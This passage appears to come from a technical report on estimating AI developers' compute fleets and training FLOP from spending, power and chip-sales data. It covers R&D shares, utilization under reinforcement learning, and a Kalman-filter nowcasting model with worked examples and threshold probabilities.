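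R&D's share of compute fell at OpenAI and appears to have risen at Anthropic, so one company's trend is a poor guide to another's. The share also depends partly on management decisions. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, and it runs all its compute as one pool. It could presumably move a large part of that pool from research to serving customers with little change in its total power use or spending.

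### From R&D to final training runs

Epoch AI had estimated that only about $500 million of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu wanted to know whether that pattern was specific to OpenAI. They got official R&D compute figures for two more companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their Hong Kong listings. Both companies also publish enough about most of their models for outsiders to estimate the training FLOP.

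They compared a year of R&D compute spending with the models each company released over a year that began one quarter later, since developers pay for the compute months before a release. For MiniMax, that meant spending from October 2024 to September 2025 and models released in 2025. They converted each model's training FLOP into dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{MFU} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

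Denain and Wu used a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for nearly every model. This is the 16-bit peak of the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They drew the other inputs at random 50,000 times. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 15% and 35% for utilization in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and $1.50 and $3.00 an hour for the price. Each draw used the same utilization and price for every model, so errors in them didn't average out across models.

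| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are central estimates. Even if the FLOP were known exactly, the ranges for price and utilization would imply a 90% interval of about a factor of two either way. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million, about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because MiniMax's R&D total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be a little too high, since its disclosed R&D compute covers outside computing services but not hardware it owns.

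Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier should have higher shares, since a company that can copy what already works needs fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. The OpenAI figure is the most relevant for a frontier developer, but it covers a single year and is an outside estimate.

These are all shares of spending, which can differ substantially from shares of FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose final runs take 10% of R&D chip-hours at 35% utilization, and the rest run at 15%. Final runs then perform 21% of the operations. An estimator should therefore apply the 10% to dollars or chip-hours, then multiply by the utilization of the final runs.

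The share and the utilization also have to come from the same set of assumptions. Denain and Wu started from FLOP, so a lower assumed utilization makes the same run look more expensive and raises its share of spending. The middle of their ranges is about 23% utilization and $2.12 an hour. Converting MiniMax's 22.6% share back to FLOP at 35% utilization and $2 an hour would give 1.6 times the FLOP that Denain and Wu started with.

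### Larger fleets, smaller final runs

A developer's final runs can shrink while its total compute grows. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that summer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled over the same year. GPT-5 probably had more post-training, so compute for the whole final run may have fallen less than pretraining compute.

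One reason was a shortage of chips. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of that size would take at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips to the run for three months, leaving fewer for serving customers and running experiments.

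Developers had also found that training an existing model to reason improved it about as much as a larger pretraining run would, with a small fraction of the compute. OpenAI was under pressure to release a better model quickly, and it could do that sooner with a smaller pretraining run. You and his colleagues expected the decline to be temporary. But an estimator who assumed that a constant share of OpenAI's growing fleet went to training would have predicted much more training compute for GPT-5 than it used.

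Comparisons between developers can fail in the same way. At the end of 2024, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had about 203,000 H100e, roughly half as many as OpenAI. Yet Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25. The GPT-4.5 figure seems to come from the model's benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. The two estimates differ by a factor of seven, so an error of that size wouldn't close the gap.

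### Reinforcement learning and utilization

The shift toward reasoning also weakens the link between chip time and FLOP. Developers train reasoning mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make better attempts more likely. Much of the chip time goes into generating the attempts.

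Generating text uses chips inefficiently because a model produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it does only about two operations with each parameter. In pretraining, the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so it spends more of its time calculating. Generating many attempts at once narrows the gap, but some attempts run much longer than others, and chips can sit idle while the last ones finish.

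Denain and Wu therefore assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, though they give two different ranges. It is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The difference matters a lot because average utilization depends on chip time:

$$\text{MFU}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-q}{u_p} + \dfrac{q}{u_r}}$$

Here $q$ is reinforcement learning's share of the run's operations, and $u_p$ and $u_r$ are utilization in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. A run might do 20% of its operations in reinforcement learning and have 30% utilization in pretraining. If utilization in reinforcement learning is 10%, the run averages 21%. If it is 5%, the run averages 15%, and reinforcement learning takes 60% of the chip time for 20% of the operations. If it is 3%, near the middle of the appendix's range, the run averages 11%.

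As reinforcement learning grows, a developer can spend more on final runs yet perform fewer operations in them. A FLOP count also becomes a worse measure of how much effort went into a model, because two models with equal training compute can differ severalfold in the chip time used to train them.

### From $8 billion to training operations

OpenAI's estimated R&D compute spending for 2025 can serve as an illustration. Suppose 10% of the $8 billion went to final runs, at $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization of the H100's 16-bit peak. The $800 million buys 400 million chip-hours, so

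$$4 \times 10^8 \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.35 \approx 5 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

That is less than a fifth of the earlier upper bound of 2.8 × 10^27, which was based only on the assumption that final runs took less than half of R&D compute. The next table shows estimates for a range of shares and includes a column for a run with enough reinforcement learning to lower utilization to 15%.

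| Final runs' share of R&D spending | H100s running all year | FLOP at 35% utilization | FLOP at 15% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 46,000 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 25% | 114,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 5.3 × 10^26 |

The estimate of compute used for final training runs varies fivefold with the share alone and more than elevenfold across the whole table. If 5% to 25% is a 90% interval for the share and the errors are lognormal, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.49, compared with 0.17 for Epoch's count of OpenAI's chips. The share then contributes about eight times as much variance as the chip count, so better satellite images or a more exact power figure would barely improve the estimate.

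Each figure in the table also covers all the models released in a year. If the largest model took half of the central estimate, its final run used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even for 2024, it is hard to check how compute was divided among models. At the same price and 35% utilization, that year's $500 million would have bought about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5. Other models may account for the difference, utilization may have been well below 35%, or the benchmark-based figure for GPT-4.5 may be too low.

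## Combining annual reports and monthly proxies in a state-space model

Even after power, spending and chip sales are converted into H100e, the results refer to different dates and don't quite agree. A state-space model combines them into one estimate for each month. It needs an assumption about how compute changes from month to month and an equation relating each source's figures to compute. The model described here adapts models of GDP, and its numerical results are illustrative.

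Popular monthly indexes of the US economy used to leave out GDP, presumably because it is quarterly. Mariano and Murasawa (2000), in *A New Coincident Index of Business Cycles*, treated GDP as a monthly series with missing values. They combined it with monthly figures for employment, income, industrial production and sales from 1959 to 1998 to estimate GDP for each month. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, used a related method on about 200 US series and updated their estimate of the current quarter's GDP growth after each of the month's 35 data releases.

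Combining data of different frequencies seems to help. Ankargren, Unosson and Yang (2019), in *A Flexible Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregression with a Steady-State Prior*, tested this on ten monthly and three quarterly US series and found that forecasts typically improved. Ecuador is a closer parallel to AI compute because its official data are sparse and GDP appears about 105 days after the quarter ends. Bajaña-Villagómez, García-Albán and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the economy at high frequency*, built a weekly index from seventeen Ecuadorian series. They had no official record of recessions to test it against, so they checked whether it showed well-known downturns.

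### Compute, growth and the training share

The model tracks three quantities for one developer:

- $x_t$, the natural log of its chip capacity in H100e at the end of month $t$.
- $g_t$, the monthly growth rate of that capacity. A fleet that triples in a year has $g = \ln 3 / 12 \approx 0.092$.
- $z_t = \ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$, where $r_t$ is the share of compute that goes to R&D, including training.

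Logs suit capacity because it grows by multiplication and the conversion factors multiply too. The formula for $z_t$ is called a logit, and it keeps the share between 0 and 100%. Adding 1 to the logit raises a share of 50% to 73%, but raises a share of 90% only to 96%.

The transition equations describe how these quantities change:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + g_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad g_t = g_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$

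Each month, capacity grows at the previous month's rate, plus a random shock $\varepsilon_t$ that allows for sudden jumps, such as the opening of a large data center. The shock $\eta_t$ allows for lasting changes in the growth rate, and $\zeta_t$ for decisions to move chips between research and customers. The sizes of these shocks determine how quickly the estimated trend changes when new data depart from it.

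In GDP models, growth usually returns to a long-run average. Mariano and Murasawa estimated that a bit over half of any month's departure from average growth carried over to the next month. A compute model could work the same way, but nobody knows what average a developer's growth should return to.

### One equation per source

Most sources fit the same measurement equation,

$$y_{i,t} = x_t + c_i + e_{i,t},$$

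where $y_{i,t}$ is the log of the published figure, $c_i$ is the log of the conversion factor for source $i$, and $e_{i,t}$ is noise. The values in this table are for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

| Published figure | What its log measures | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity on one date | $x_t + c$ | 1/890 megawatt per H100e, so $c = -6.8$ |
| Cloud spending in one month | $x_t + c$ | $1.70 × 730 hours, so $c = 7.1$ |
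| Nvidia's total sales to date, a quarter earlier | $x_t + c$ | 1 ÷ OpenAI's share of those chips |
| R&D compute spending ÷ spending on serving users | $z_t$ | None |
| Cloud spending over a year | Log of a sum of twelve months | $1.70 × 730 hours |

The factor for converting Nvidia's sales into OpenAI's compute can be rough. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so OpenAI's 1.74 million was about 13% of the total. But calculating that share requires an estimate of OpenAI's fleet, so sales data are more useful for tracking the fleet's growth than for estimating its size.

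If compute costs the same for research and serving, the log of the spending ratio equals the logit of the R&D share, so the ratio needs no conversion factor. OpenAI's estimated spending of $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference puts $z$ at 1.0 for 2024. Spending of $8 billion on each puts it at zero for 2025. Outsiders have so little data on the final runs' share of R&D compute, or on their utilization, that it makes more sense to treat both as constants with wide margins than to track them monthly.

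In GDP models, economists have to estimate how sensitive each indicator is to the economy. Mariano and Murasawa found that a common movement that raised GDP by 1% raised industrial production by 2.1% and employment by only 0.5%. This step is unnecessary in the compute model because a fleet twice as large has twice the power capacity and costs twice as much to rent, as long as the conversion factors stay the same.

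However, the data determine only the sum of $x_t$ and $c_i$. If every conversion factor is 10% too high, the model will fit just as well with compute about 10% too low. More months of the same proxies won't fix this, so the level of compute has to come from outside knowledge of the conversion factors, such as Epoch AI's ranges.

### Predicting and updating

The Kalman filter works through the months in order, and each month has two steps. Let $a$ be the current estimate of the three quantities and $P$ the matrix of their variances and covariances. The prediction step carries both forward:

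$$a_{t|t-1} = T\,a_{t-1|t-1}, \qquad P_{t|t-1} = T\,P_{t-1|t-1}\,T' + Q$$

The subscript $t|t-1$ means "for month $t$, using data up to month $t-1$". The matrix $T$ contains the transition equations, so it adds the growth rate to the level. $Q$ contains the variances of the shocks, which make the prediction less certain than the estimate it started from.

The update step compares the prediction with the new figure:

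$$v_t = y_t - c - Z\,a_{t|t-1}, \qquad K_t = P_{t|t-1}Z'\,(Z P_{t|t-1} Z' + H)^{-1}$$

$$a_{t|t} = a_{t|t-1} + K_t v_t, \qquad P_{t|t} = P_{t|t-1} - K_t Z P_{t|t-1}$$

$Z$ selects the quantity that the figure measures, and $H$ is the variance of the figure's noise. The innovation $v_t$ is the gap between the figure and its prediction. The gain $K_t$ is the fraction of that gap that the filter adds to its estimate. With only one quantity to estimate, the gain is $P/(P+H)$, so a noisy figure (large $H$) moves an already precise estimate (small $P$) very little.

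The two estimates of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 make a simple example. The power model gives 1.74 million H100e and the cloud-spending model gives 1.64 million. Their 90% intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.17 and 0.23 on the log scale. Take the power estimate as the prediction and the spending estimate as the new figure:

$$K = \frac{0.17^2}{0.17^2 + 0.23^2} = 0.35, \qquad v = \ln\frac{1.64}{1.74} = -0.059$$

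The filter therefore lowers the log estimate by 0.35 × 0.059, or 0.021, which gives 1.70 million H100e. The new standard deviation is $0.17\sqrt{1-0.35} \approx 0.137$, so the 90% interval is 1.36 to 2.13 million. Starting from the spending estimate and updating with the power estimate gives the same answer.

This calculation treats both estimates as lognormal, although the power model's interval extends further below its central estimate than above it. The lower end of the merged interval is therefore probably a little too high.

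The filter's new variance also doesn't depend on whether the figures agree. If the spending model had given 3.4 million, the merged estimate would have been 2.20 million, with an interval of 1.76 to 2.76 million. That interval is just as narrow in proportion but excludes both original estimates. The only warning would have been an innovation 2.3 times its expected standard deviation.

### Errors that two sources share

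Merging helps less if the two estimates tend to err in the same direction. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The best weight on the power estimate, and the variance of the combination, are

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

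where $\sigma_1$ is 0.17 for power and $\sigma_2$ is 0.23 for spending.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on power | Merged estimate | 90% interval | Reduction in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 1.70 million | 1.36–2.13 million | 20% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 1.71 million | 1.33–2.19 million | 11% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 1.72 million | 1.31–2.25 million | 4% |
| 0.74 | 100% | 1.74 million | 1.32–2.30 million | None |

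The last column compares the merged estimate with the power estimate alone. At a correlation of 0.5, four-fifths of the benefit of merging is lost. At 0.74, which is 0.17 divided by 0.23, the spending estimate adds nothing. Above 0.74, its weight is negative, because a spending estimate below the power estimate is then a sign that both are too low.

The true correlation is unknown, but the two models have few inputs in common. One depends on what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt and how much power each server needs, and the other on rental prices and how spending grew within the year. Both use OpenAI's definition of its own compute, so if that definition leaves out the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, both estimates do too.

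Epoch AI's judgment may also have linked the two estimates. It reads the gigawatt figures as IT power partly because the facility reading would imply a surprisingly small fleet. If the spending data helped make that fleet look too small, merging the two estimates counts the same evidence twice. A correlation between 0 and 0.5 seems plausible, so the merged interval is probably 4% to 20% narrower than the interval from the power estimate alone. Epoch AI therefore loses little precision by relying on the power model and using spending as a check.

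Correlation between errors over time matters more for a monthly model. Suppose a monthly spending series has an error of 0.23 in each reading. If the errors are independent, the average of twelve readings has an error of 0.07. But an estimator who assumes the wrong rental price in January will usually still have it wrong in December. If any two months' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of twelve readings has an error of 0.21, only slightly less than that of a single reading.

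If a filter treats a proxy's errors as independent from month to month, its uncertainty estimates will soon become far too small. The usual remedy is to split the error into a lasting part and monthly noise, and to add the lasting part to the model's hidden states with its own starting uncertainty. The filter then estimates over time how far the spending series runs above or below the other sources, and it can't average away an error that they all share.

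### Months without data

Most months have no official figure, and the proxies' latest data points fall on different dates. In early December 2026, Anthropic's published compute expense runs to the end of September, while indexes of chip rental prices run to the current day. Giannone and colleagues call this pattern a "jagged edge".

Economists handle the gaps in several ways that give the same estimates. Ankargren and colleagues delete the measurement equation for any month in which a figure is missing. Giannone and colleagues keep the equation but set its noise variance to infinity, which makes the gain zero. Mariano and Murasawa fill each gap with an arbitrary number unrelated to the model and change the equation so that the number doesn't affect the estimates. In all three, a month without any data has a prediction step but no effective update.

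OpenAI's fleet in 2026 shows what this does to the uncertainty. Start from 1.72 million H100e at the end of 2025 with a standard deviation of 0.16, roughly the merged result at a correlation of 0.5. Assume that the fleet triples every year, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on the monthly growth rate. (That allows growth of anywhere from 1.7-fold to 5.4-fold a year at 90% confidence.) To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out new shocks. After eleven months of pure prediction, the estimate for the end of November is 4.7 million, and its standard deviation is

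$$\sqrt{0.16^2 + (11 \times 0.03)^2} \approx 0.37.$$

The 90% interval is 2.6 to 8.6 million. Uncertainty about growth now accounts for four-fifths of the variance, so a better estimate for December 2025 would hardly improve the nowcast.

The only figure for 2026 is OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion on compute. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, and with spending tripling over the year, the plan implies about 5.0 million H100e at the end of November. We assign this figure a standard deviation of 0.3 because it is based on a plan and the price may have changed. The filter closes 60% of the gap between its prediction and this figure, which moves the estimate to 4.9 million, with an interval of 3.4 to 7.2 million.

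The update also raises the estimated growth rate from 3.0-fold to 3.1-fold a year and reduces its uncertainty by more than a quarter, even though the new figure doesn't measure growth. A fleet larger than predicted has probably been growing faster than assumed, and the covariance in $P$ represents this connection.

### When a year's total arrives

A figure for one date, such as a year-end power capacity, enters the filter in that month. A year's spending needs an extra step because it depends on all twelve months. In *Dynamic Factor Analysis with Nonlinear Temporal Aggregation Constraints*, Proietti and Moauro add a running total, called a cumulator, to the model's hidden quantities. For calendar years, it restarts each January and adds each month's spending, and the model compares it with the official figure whenever there is one. This suits Anthropic's accounts well, since the running total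 for 2026 should be $8.945 billion at the end of June and $18.808 billion at the end of September.

Annual reports are published after the year they cover. When Anthropic publishes its total for 2026, the estimator enters it as a measurement for December 2026 and reruns the filter from that month to the present.

The filter's estimates for earlier months still don't reflect the new total. To revise them, the estimator runs a smoother, which works backward from the last month, $N$:

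$$a_{t|N} = a_{t|t} + P_{t|t}\,T'\,P_{t+1|t}^{-1}\,(a_{t+1|N} - a_{t+1|t})$$

The term in brackets is the amount by which later data changed the estimate for the following month. The smoother adds part of that change to the estimate for month $t$, then does the same for month $t-1$.

If the monthly estimates for a year add up to less than the reported total, the smoother divides the gap among the months:

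$$\text{correction to month } m = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{month } m,\ \text{total})}{\text{Var}(\text{total})} \times \text{gap}$$

*Efficient Estimation of State-Space Mixed-Frequency VARs* (Chan, Poon and Zhu, 2021) gives a matrix version of this formula. Less certain monthly estimates receive larger corrections. Suppose the monthly estimates of OpenAI's 2026 spending add up to $5 billion less than the reported total. If the December 2025 estimate was precise and errors then built up like a random walk, the January estimate rises by $0.09 billion (2% of the gap), June's by $0.44 billion (9%) and December's by $0.60 billion (12%). An unexpected annual total therefore changes the estimates most at the end of the year, which also shifts the nowcast for the following months.

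For Anthropic, by contrast, the nine-month figure already fixes total spending through September, so the whole gap between the model's estimate and the annual total would go to October, November and December.

Statistical offices split totals with a simpler technique, the Chow–Lin method, which *Disaggregating Time-Series with Many Indicators* (2023) describes. It estimates how a quarterly series depends on monthly indicators, uses that relationship to predict each month, and spreads the remaining quarterly error over the months so that they add up to the quarterly total. Estimating the relationship requires many more official figures than OpenAI has published. Like the smoother, the method produces months that match the total exactly, which makes the result look more accurate than it may be. *tempdisagg* (2025), which presents software for such methods, points out that exact matching makes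 comparisons within the sample uninformative. Any two methods will reproduce the annual figures perfectly, even if they disagree about every month.

Annual totals are also poor evidence about recent growth. Mariano and Murasawa showed that quarterly GDP growth is a weighted sum of five monthly growth rates, with the most weight on the middle one. By the same reasoning, growth between annual totals is a weighted sum of 23 monthly rates. For growth between the 2025 and 2026 totals, the change from December 2025 to January 2026 gets the most weight, and the change from November to December 2026 gets only a twelfth as much. If a developer's growth slowed sharply in the autumn of 2026, the annual totals would barely show it.

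### The log of a sum

The model uses the log of monthly spending, but a year's bill is the sum of the monthly dollar amounts. That sum is not a linear function of the monthly logs, so the annual total doesn't fit the Kalman filter, which requires linear equations.

Mariano and Murasawa got around this by treating a quarter's GDP as the geometric mean of its three monthly values. The log of a geometric mean is the average of the logs, so the equation becomes linear. The error is negligible for GDP because, at the average growth in their data of 0.8% a quarter, the geometric and ordinary means of three months differ by two or three parts in a million.

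AI compute grows far too fast for that. If monthly spending rises smoothly by a factor of $R$ over a year, the true total exceeds twelve times the geometric mean by a factor of about

$$\frac{R-1}{\sqrt{R}\,\ln R}.$$

This factor is 1.05 when spending triples and 1.24 when it grows tenfold, so twelve times the geometric mean understates the year's total by about 5% and 19% respectively. At Anthropic's recent growth of fourfold a year, the shortfall is about 8%.

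When the annual total is known and the monthly values are not, the error is in the opposite direction. A model that must match the reported total overestimates monthly levels by about 5% if compute tripled and by nearly a quarter if it grew tenfold. Five percent is small relative to a standard deviation of 0.17, but it biases the estimates upward every year.

The error also depends on how spending changes over the year. If spending stays flat for six months, triples overnight and then stays flat again, the shortfall is 13%, compared with 5% for smooth growth. Large clusters come online in steps, so a fixed correction for smooth growth isn't always enough. The bias cancels in a comparison of two years with the same pattern of growth, because both totals are off by the same proportion.

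Proietti and Moauro remove the error by iteration. They start with a trial path $\tilde{x}_t$ for the monthly logs and replace each month's level with a straight-line approximation around it:

$$e^{x_t} \approx e^{\tilde{x}_t}\,(1 + x_t - \tilde{x}_t)$$

The sum of the months is now linear in $x_t$, so the ordinary filter and smoother can handle it. The smoothed path becomes the next trial path, and the process repeats until the path stops changing. At that point $x_t$ equals $\tilde{x}_t$, the approximation is exact, and the months add up to the reported total.

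The method converges quickly. Suppose the trial path adds up to $12 billion, OpenAI's reported total is $16.3 billion, and only the overall level is uncertain. The first round overshoots to $17.17 billion, the second gives $16.32 billion, and the third gives $16.30 billion. *Estimation of Common Factors under Cross-Sectional and Temporal Aggregation Constraints* (Proietti, 2008) used the same approach on 149 series for the euro area, so a model of one developer should pose no difficulty. But the method finds only the single most probable path, and its intervals still come from the straight-line approximation.

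*Simulation smoothing for nowcasting with large mixed-frequency VARs* (Ankargren and Jonéus, 2019) describes a standard procedure for simulating the range of possible paths. The computer first simulates a random history of the hidden quantities, along with the data that history would have produced. It then subtracts the simulated data from the real data, runs the filter and smoother on the difference, and adds the simulated history back. This gives one random path that fits the real data. Repeating the procedure thousands of times shows how uncertain each month's estimate is.

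This procedure also assumes linear equations, so annual totals need one more step. The estimator can draw paths using only the monthly proxies, add up the dollars in each path, and give more weight to paths whose totals are close to the reported figure. This becomes inefficient with many series or many totals, because few random paths match them all. An ordinary laptop is fast enough for one developer and a handful of annual figures.

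Chan and colleagues suggest the shortcut of keeping the geometric mean and treating the approximation error as extra measurement noise. This works when the errors are small and can have either sign. Fast growth always produces an error of the same sign, so the extra noise would widen the interval without correcting its center.

### The probability of having crossed a threshold

The filter's result is a probability distribution, so it can answer yes-or-no questions. If the log of compute has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the probability that compute exceeds a threshold $C^*$ is

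$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m - \ln C^*}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The merged estimate puts the probability that OpenAI had more than 2 million H100e at the end of 2025 at 12% if the errors are independent and 18% if their correlation is 0.5. The power estimate alone puts it at 21%. Assuming correlated errors raises the merged estimate's probability by half, although it changes the central estimate by only 1%.

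The legal thresholds apply to the compute of a single model. The earlier illustration put OpenAI's largest final run of 2025 at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming it took half of the compute for all final runs. Uncertainty about the final runs' share of R&D spending alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.49. Uncertainty about utilization, R&D spending and the largest model's share could easily bring the total to 0.7. The table shows the probability that the run exceeded each threshold for a standard deviation of 0.7 and for two other values.

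| Threshold | Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.3% | 2% | 8% |

Greater uncertainty moves every probability toward 50%, so an overconfident model is most misleading far from the central estimate. At 10^27 FLOP, using a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true value is 1.0 makes the probability about thirty times too small.

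Whether a developer has *ever* crossed a threshold depends on its largest run to date, but the formula covers only one run at a time. Suppose three models each have a 30% chance of having crossed. The chance that at least one did is 66% if their errors are independent, but only 30% if the same wrong assumption about utilization affects all three equally. To account for this, the estimator simulates thousands of complete histories, each with its own conversion factors and training runs, and calculates the fraction in which any run crossed the threshold.

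Announcing a crossing also requires a rule for when to do it. In a study of recessions in Ecuador, Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues called a recession when its probability first passed 65%, dated its start to when the probability had passed 50%, and called its end only when the probability fell below 35%. The gap between 65% and 35% keeps small revisions from reversing the call. The estimated probability that a model has crossed a compute threshold can also fall, for instance if OpenAI's next power figure is lower than expected, even though a crossing can't be undone.

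## Setting the model's parameters with only a few annual reports

Before running the Kalman filter, the user has to specify how noisy each source is and how much compute can change from one month to the next. GDP forecasters estimate these parameters from hundreds of quarterly figures, mostly by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable. An AI developer has published perhaps three to five annual figures, which is too few for this method to work.

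### Five unknowns, three figures

Consider a stripped-down annual model. Log compute $x_t$ grows at rate $g$ with random shocks, and the published log figure $y_t$ adds a conversion factor $c$ and some noise:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + g + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + c + e_t$$

The unknowns are the starting level, $g$, $c$, and the standard deviations $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and $\sigma_e$ of the shocks and the noise. OpenAI has published three figures. As in the monthly model, the data can determine only the sum of $c$ and the level. Fitting that sum and the growth rate uses up two of the three figures. All that remains is one number, the change in growth from one year to the next:

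$$d = y_3 - 2y_2 + y_1, \qquad \text{Var}(d) = 2\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + 6\sigma_e^2$$

For OpenAI's 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts, $d$ is 0.054, so restricted maximum likelihood, which first removes the level and growth rate, sets $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + 6\sigma_e^2$ to 0.0029. Every pair of values that satisfies this equation fits equally well. The possibilities range from exact figures with growth that varies by about 4% a year to perfectly steady growth with figures that are off by about 2%.

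Both extremes are far too optimistic. Rounding alone would typically produce a $d$ of about 0.18, so it's partly luck that OpenAI's figures lie so close to a straight line on a log scale. An estimator who trusted the fit would make the interval for the 2026 nowcast much too narrow.

A monthly proxy supplies many more observations, and in principle a long enough series can separate shocks from noise. If one month's reading is too high, the next month's change will tend to be too low, while a real jump in compute causes no such reversal.

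In practice, estimating the parameters reliably takes a very long series. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, simulated 1,400 series of 100 observations each from a model much like this one, then tried to recover the hidden quantity. In 29.6% of cases, the error was more than 50% higher with estimated parameters than with the true ones. These failures were most common when the measurement noise was larger than the real changes. Often the estimated measurement noise was close to zero, so the model followed every fluctuation in the data. Series of 500 observations still had problems, but fixing the measurement noise at its true value cut the failure rate to 5.0%.

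One hundred months is more than eight years, about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. The simulated quantity kept returning to its average. The problems were milder in versions where changes lasted, as they do in a chip fleet, so the 29.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for compute. Supplying the noise level from outside is still the remedy.

### What each anchor adds

A proxy with no anchor can't give the level of compute at all. For any path $\delta_t$,

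$$y_t = x_t + c_t = (x_t + \delta_t) + (c_t - \delta_t),$$

so compute can be higher by $\delta_t$ and the conversion factor lower by the same amount without changing the proxy. If the conversion factor is constant, $\delta_t$ has to be constant too, and the proxy still shows growth correctly. If the factor can drift, even growth is unknown. A cloud bill that triples could mean three times as many chips or the same chips at three times the price.

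An estimator can calculate the conversion factor for one date from a single anchor, but needs a second to measure how much it has changed since. For example, OpenAI's spending can serve as the proxy, with the fleet estimates based on its power figures as anchors. At the end of 2024, spending of $10.2 billion a year and a fleet of 386,000 H100e imply a price of $3.02 per H100e-hour. An estimator with only that anchor would apply the same price to the $24.5 billion annual rate at the end of 2025 and get about 930,000 H100e. The second anchor puts the fleet at 1.74 million, which implies that the price had fallen to $1.61 and that the one-anchor estimate was 47% too low.

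Some of that fall may come from errors in the anchors. The log price fell by 0.63. If each fleet estimate has an independent error of 0.17, the measured fall has a standard deviation of 0.24, before counting any error in the spending rates. Two anchors give only one measurement of drift, so testing whether the drift was steady requires a third.

The closest published analogue is *Forecasting with Alternative Data* (Fleder and Shah, 2020), which estimated companies' revenue from weekly or biweekly card-spending data. The data covered an unknown fraction of each company's sales, which is the same problem as an unknown conversion factor. With the card data alone, several sets of parameters can be equally likely, but adding quarterly revenue reports made it possible to estimate all the parameters. Across 34 companies and 306 quarters, the model's typical error was 2.7, compared with 3.2 for Wall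 Street analysts, and it was more accurate than the analysts in 57% of quarters.

That is encouraging, but those companies had about nine quarterly reports each. The test also left out one quarter at a time and trained the model on the rest, including later quarters that a real nowcaster wouldn't have. Fleder and Shah proved that the error shrinks as reports become more frequent, so estimates of Anthropic should improve if it starts reporting every quarter.

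### Priors from engineering and prices

Engineers and chip buyers already know a good deal about the conversion factors. An H100 server has the same power rating whoever rents it. In Bayesian statistics, such knowledge enters the model as a prior, a probability distribution for a parameter before the model sees any data. If a source gives a 90% interval from $L$ to $U$ for a roughly lognormal quantity, the prior's mean and standard deviation on the log scale are

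$$m = \frac{\ln L + \ln U}{2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln U - \ln L}{3.29},$$

because the middle 90% of a normal distribution spans 3.29 standard deviations. The table applies this to ranges that Epoch AI uses for Anthropic.

| Input | 90% range | Center | $\sigma$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per H100e-hour, 2024 | $1.50–2.50 | $1.94 | 0.155 | 0.024 |
| Cloud spending, 2025 | $5.67–8.16 billion | $6.80 billion | 0.111 | 0.012 |
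| IT power, end of 2025 | 1.0–1.9 GW | 1.38 GW | 0.195 | 0.038 |
| Adjustment to Trainium2's H100e per megawatt | 0.85–1.20 | 1.01 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| Adjustment to other chips' H100e per megawatt | 0.80–1.25 | 1.00 | 0.136 | 0.018 |

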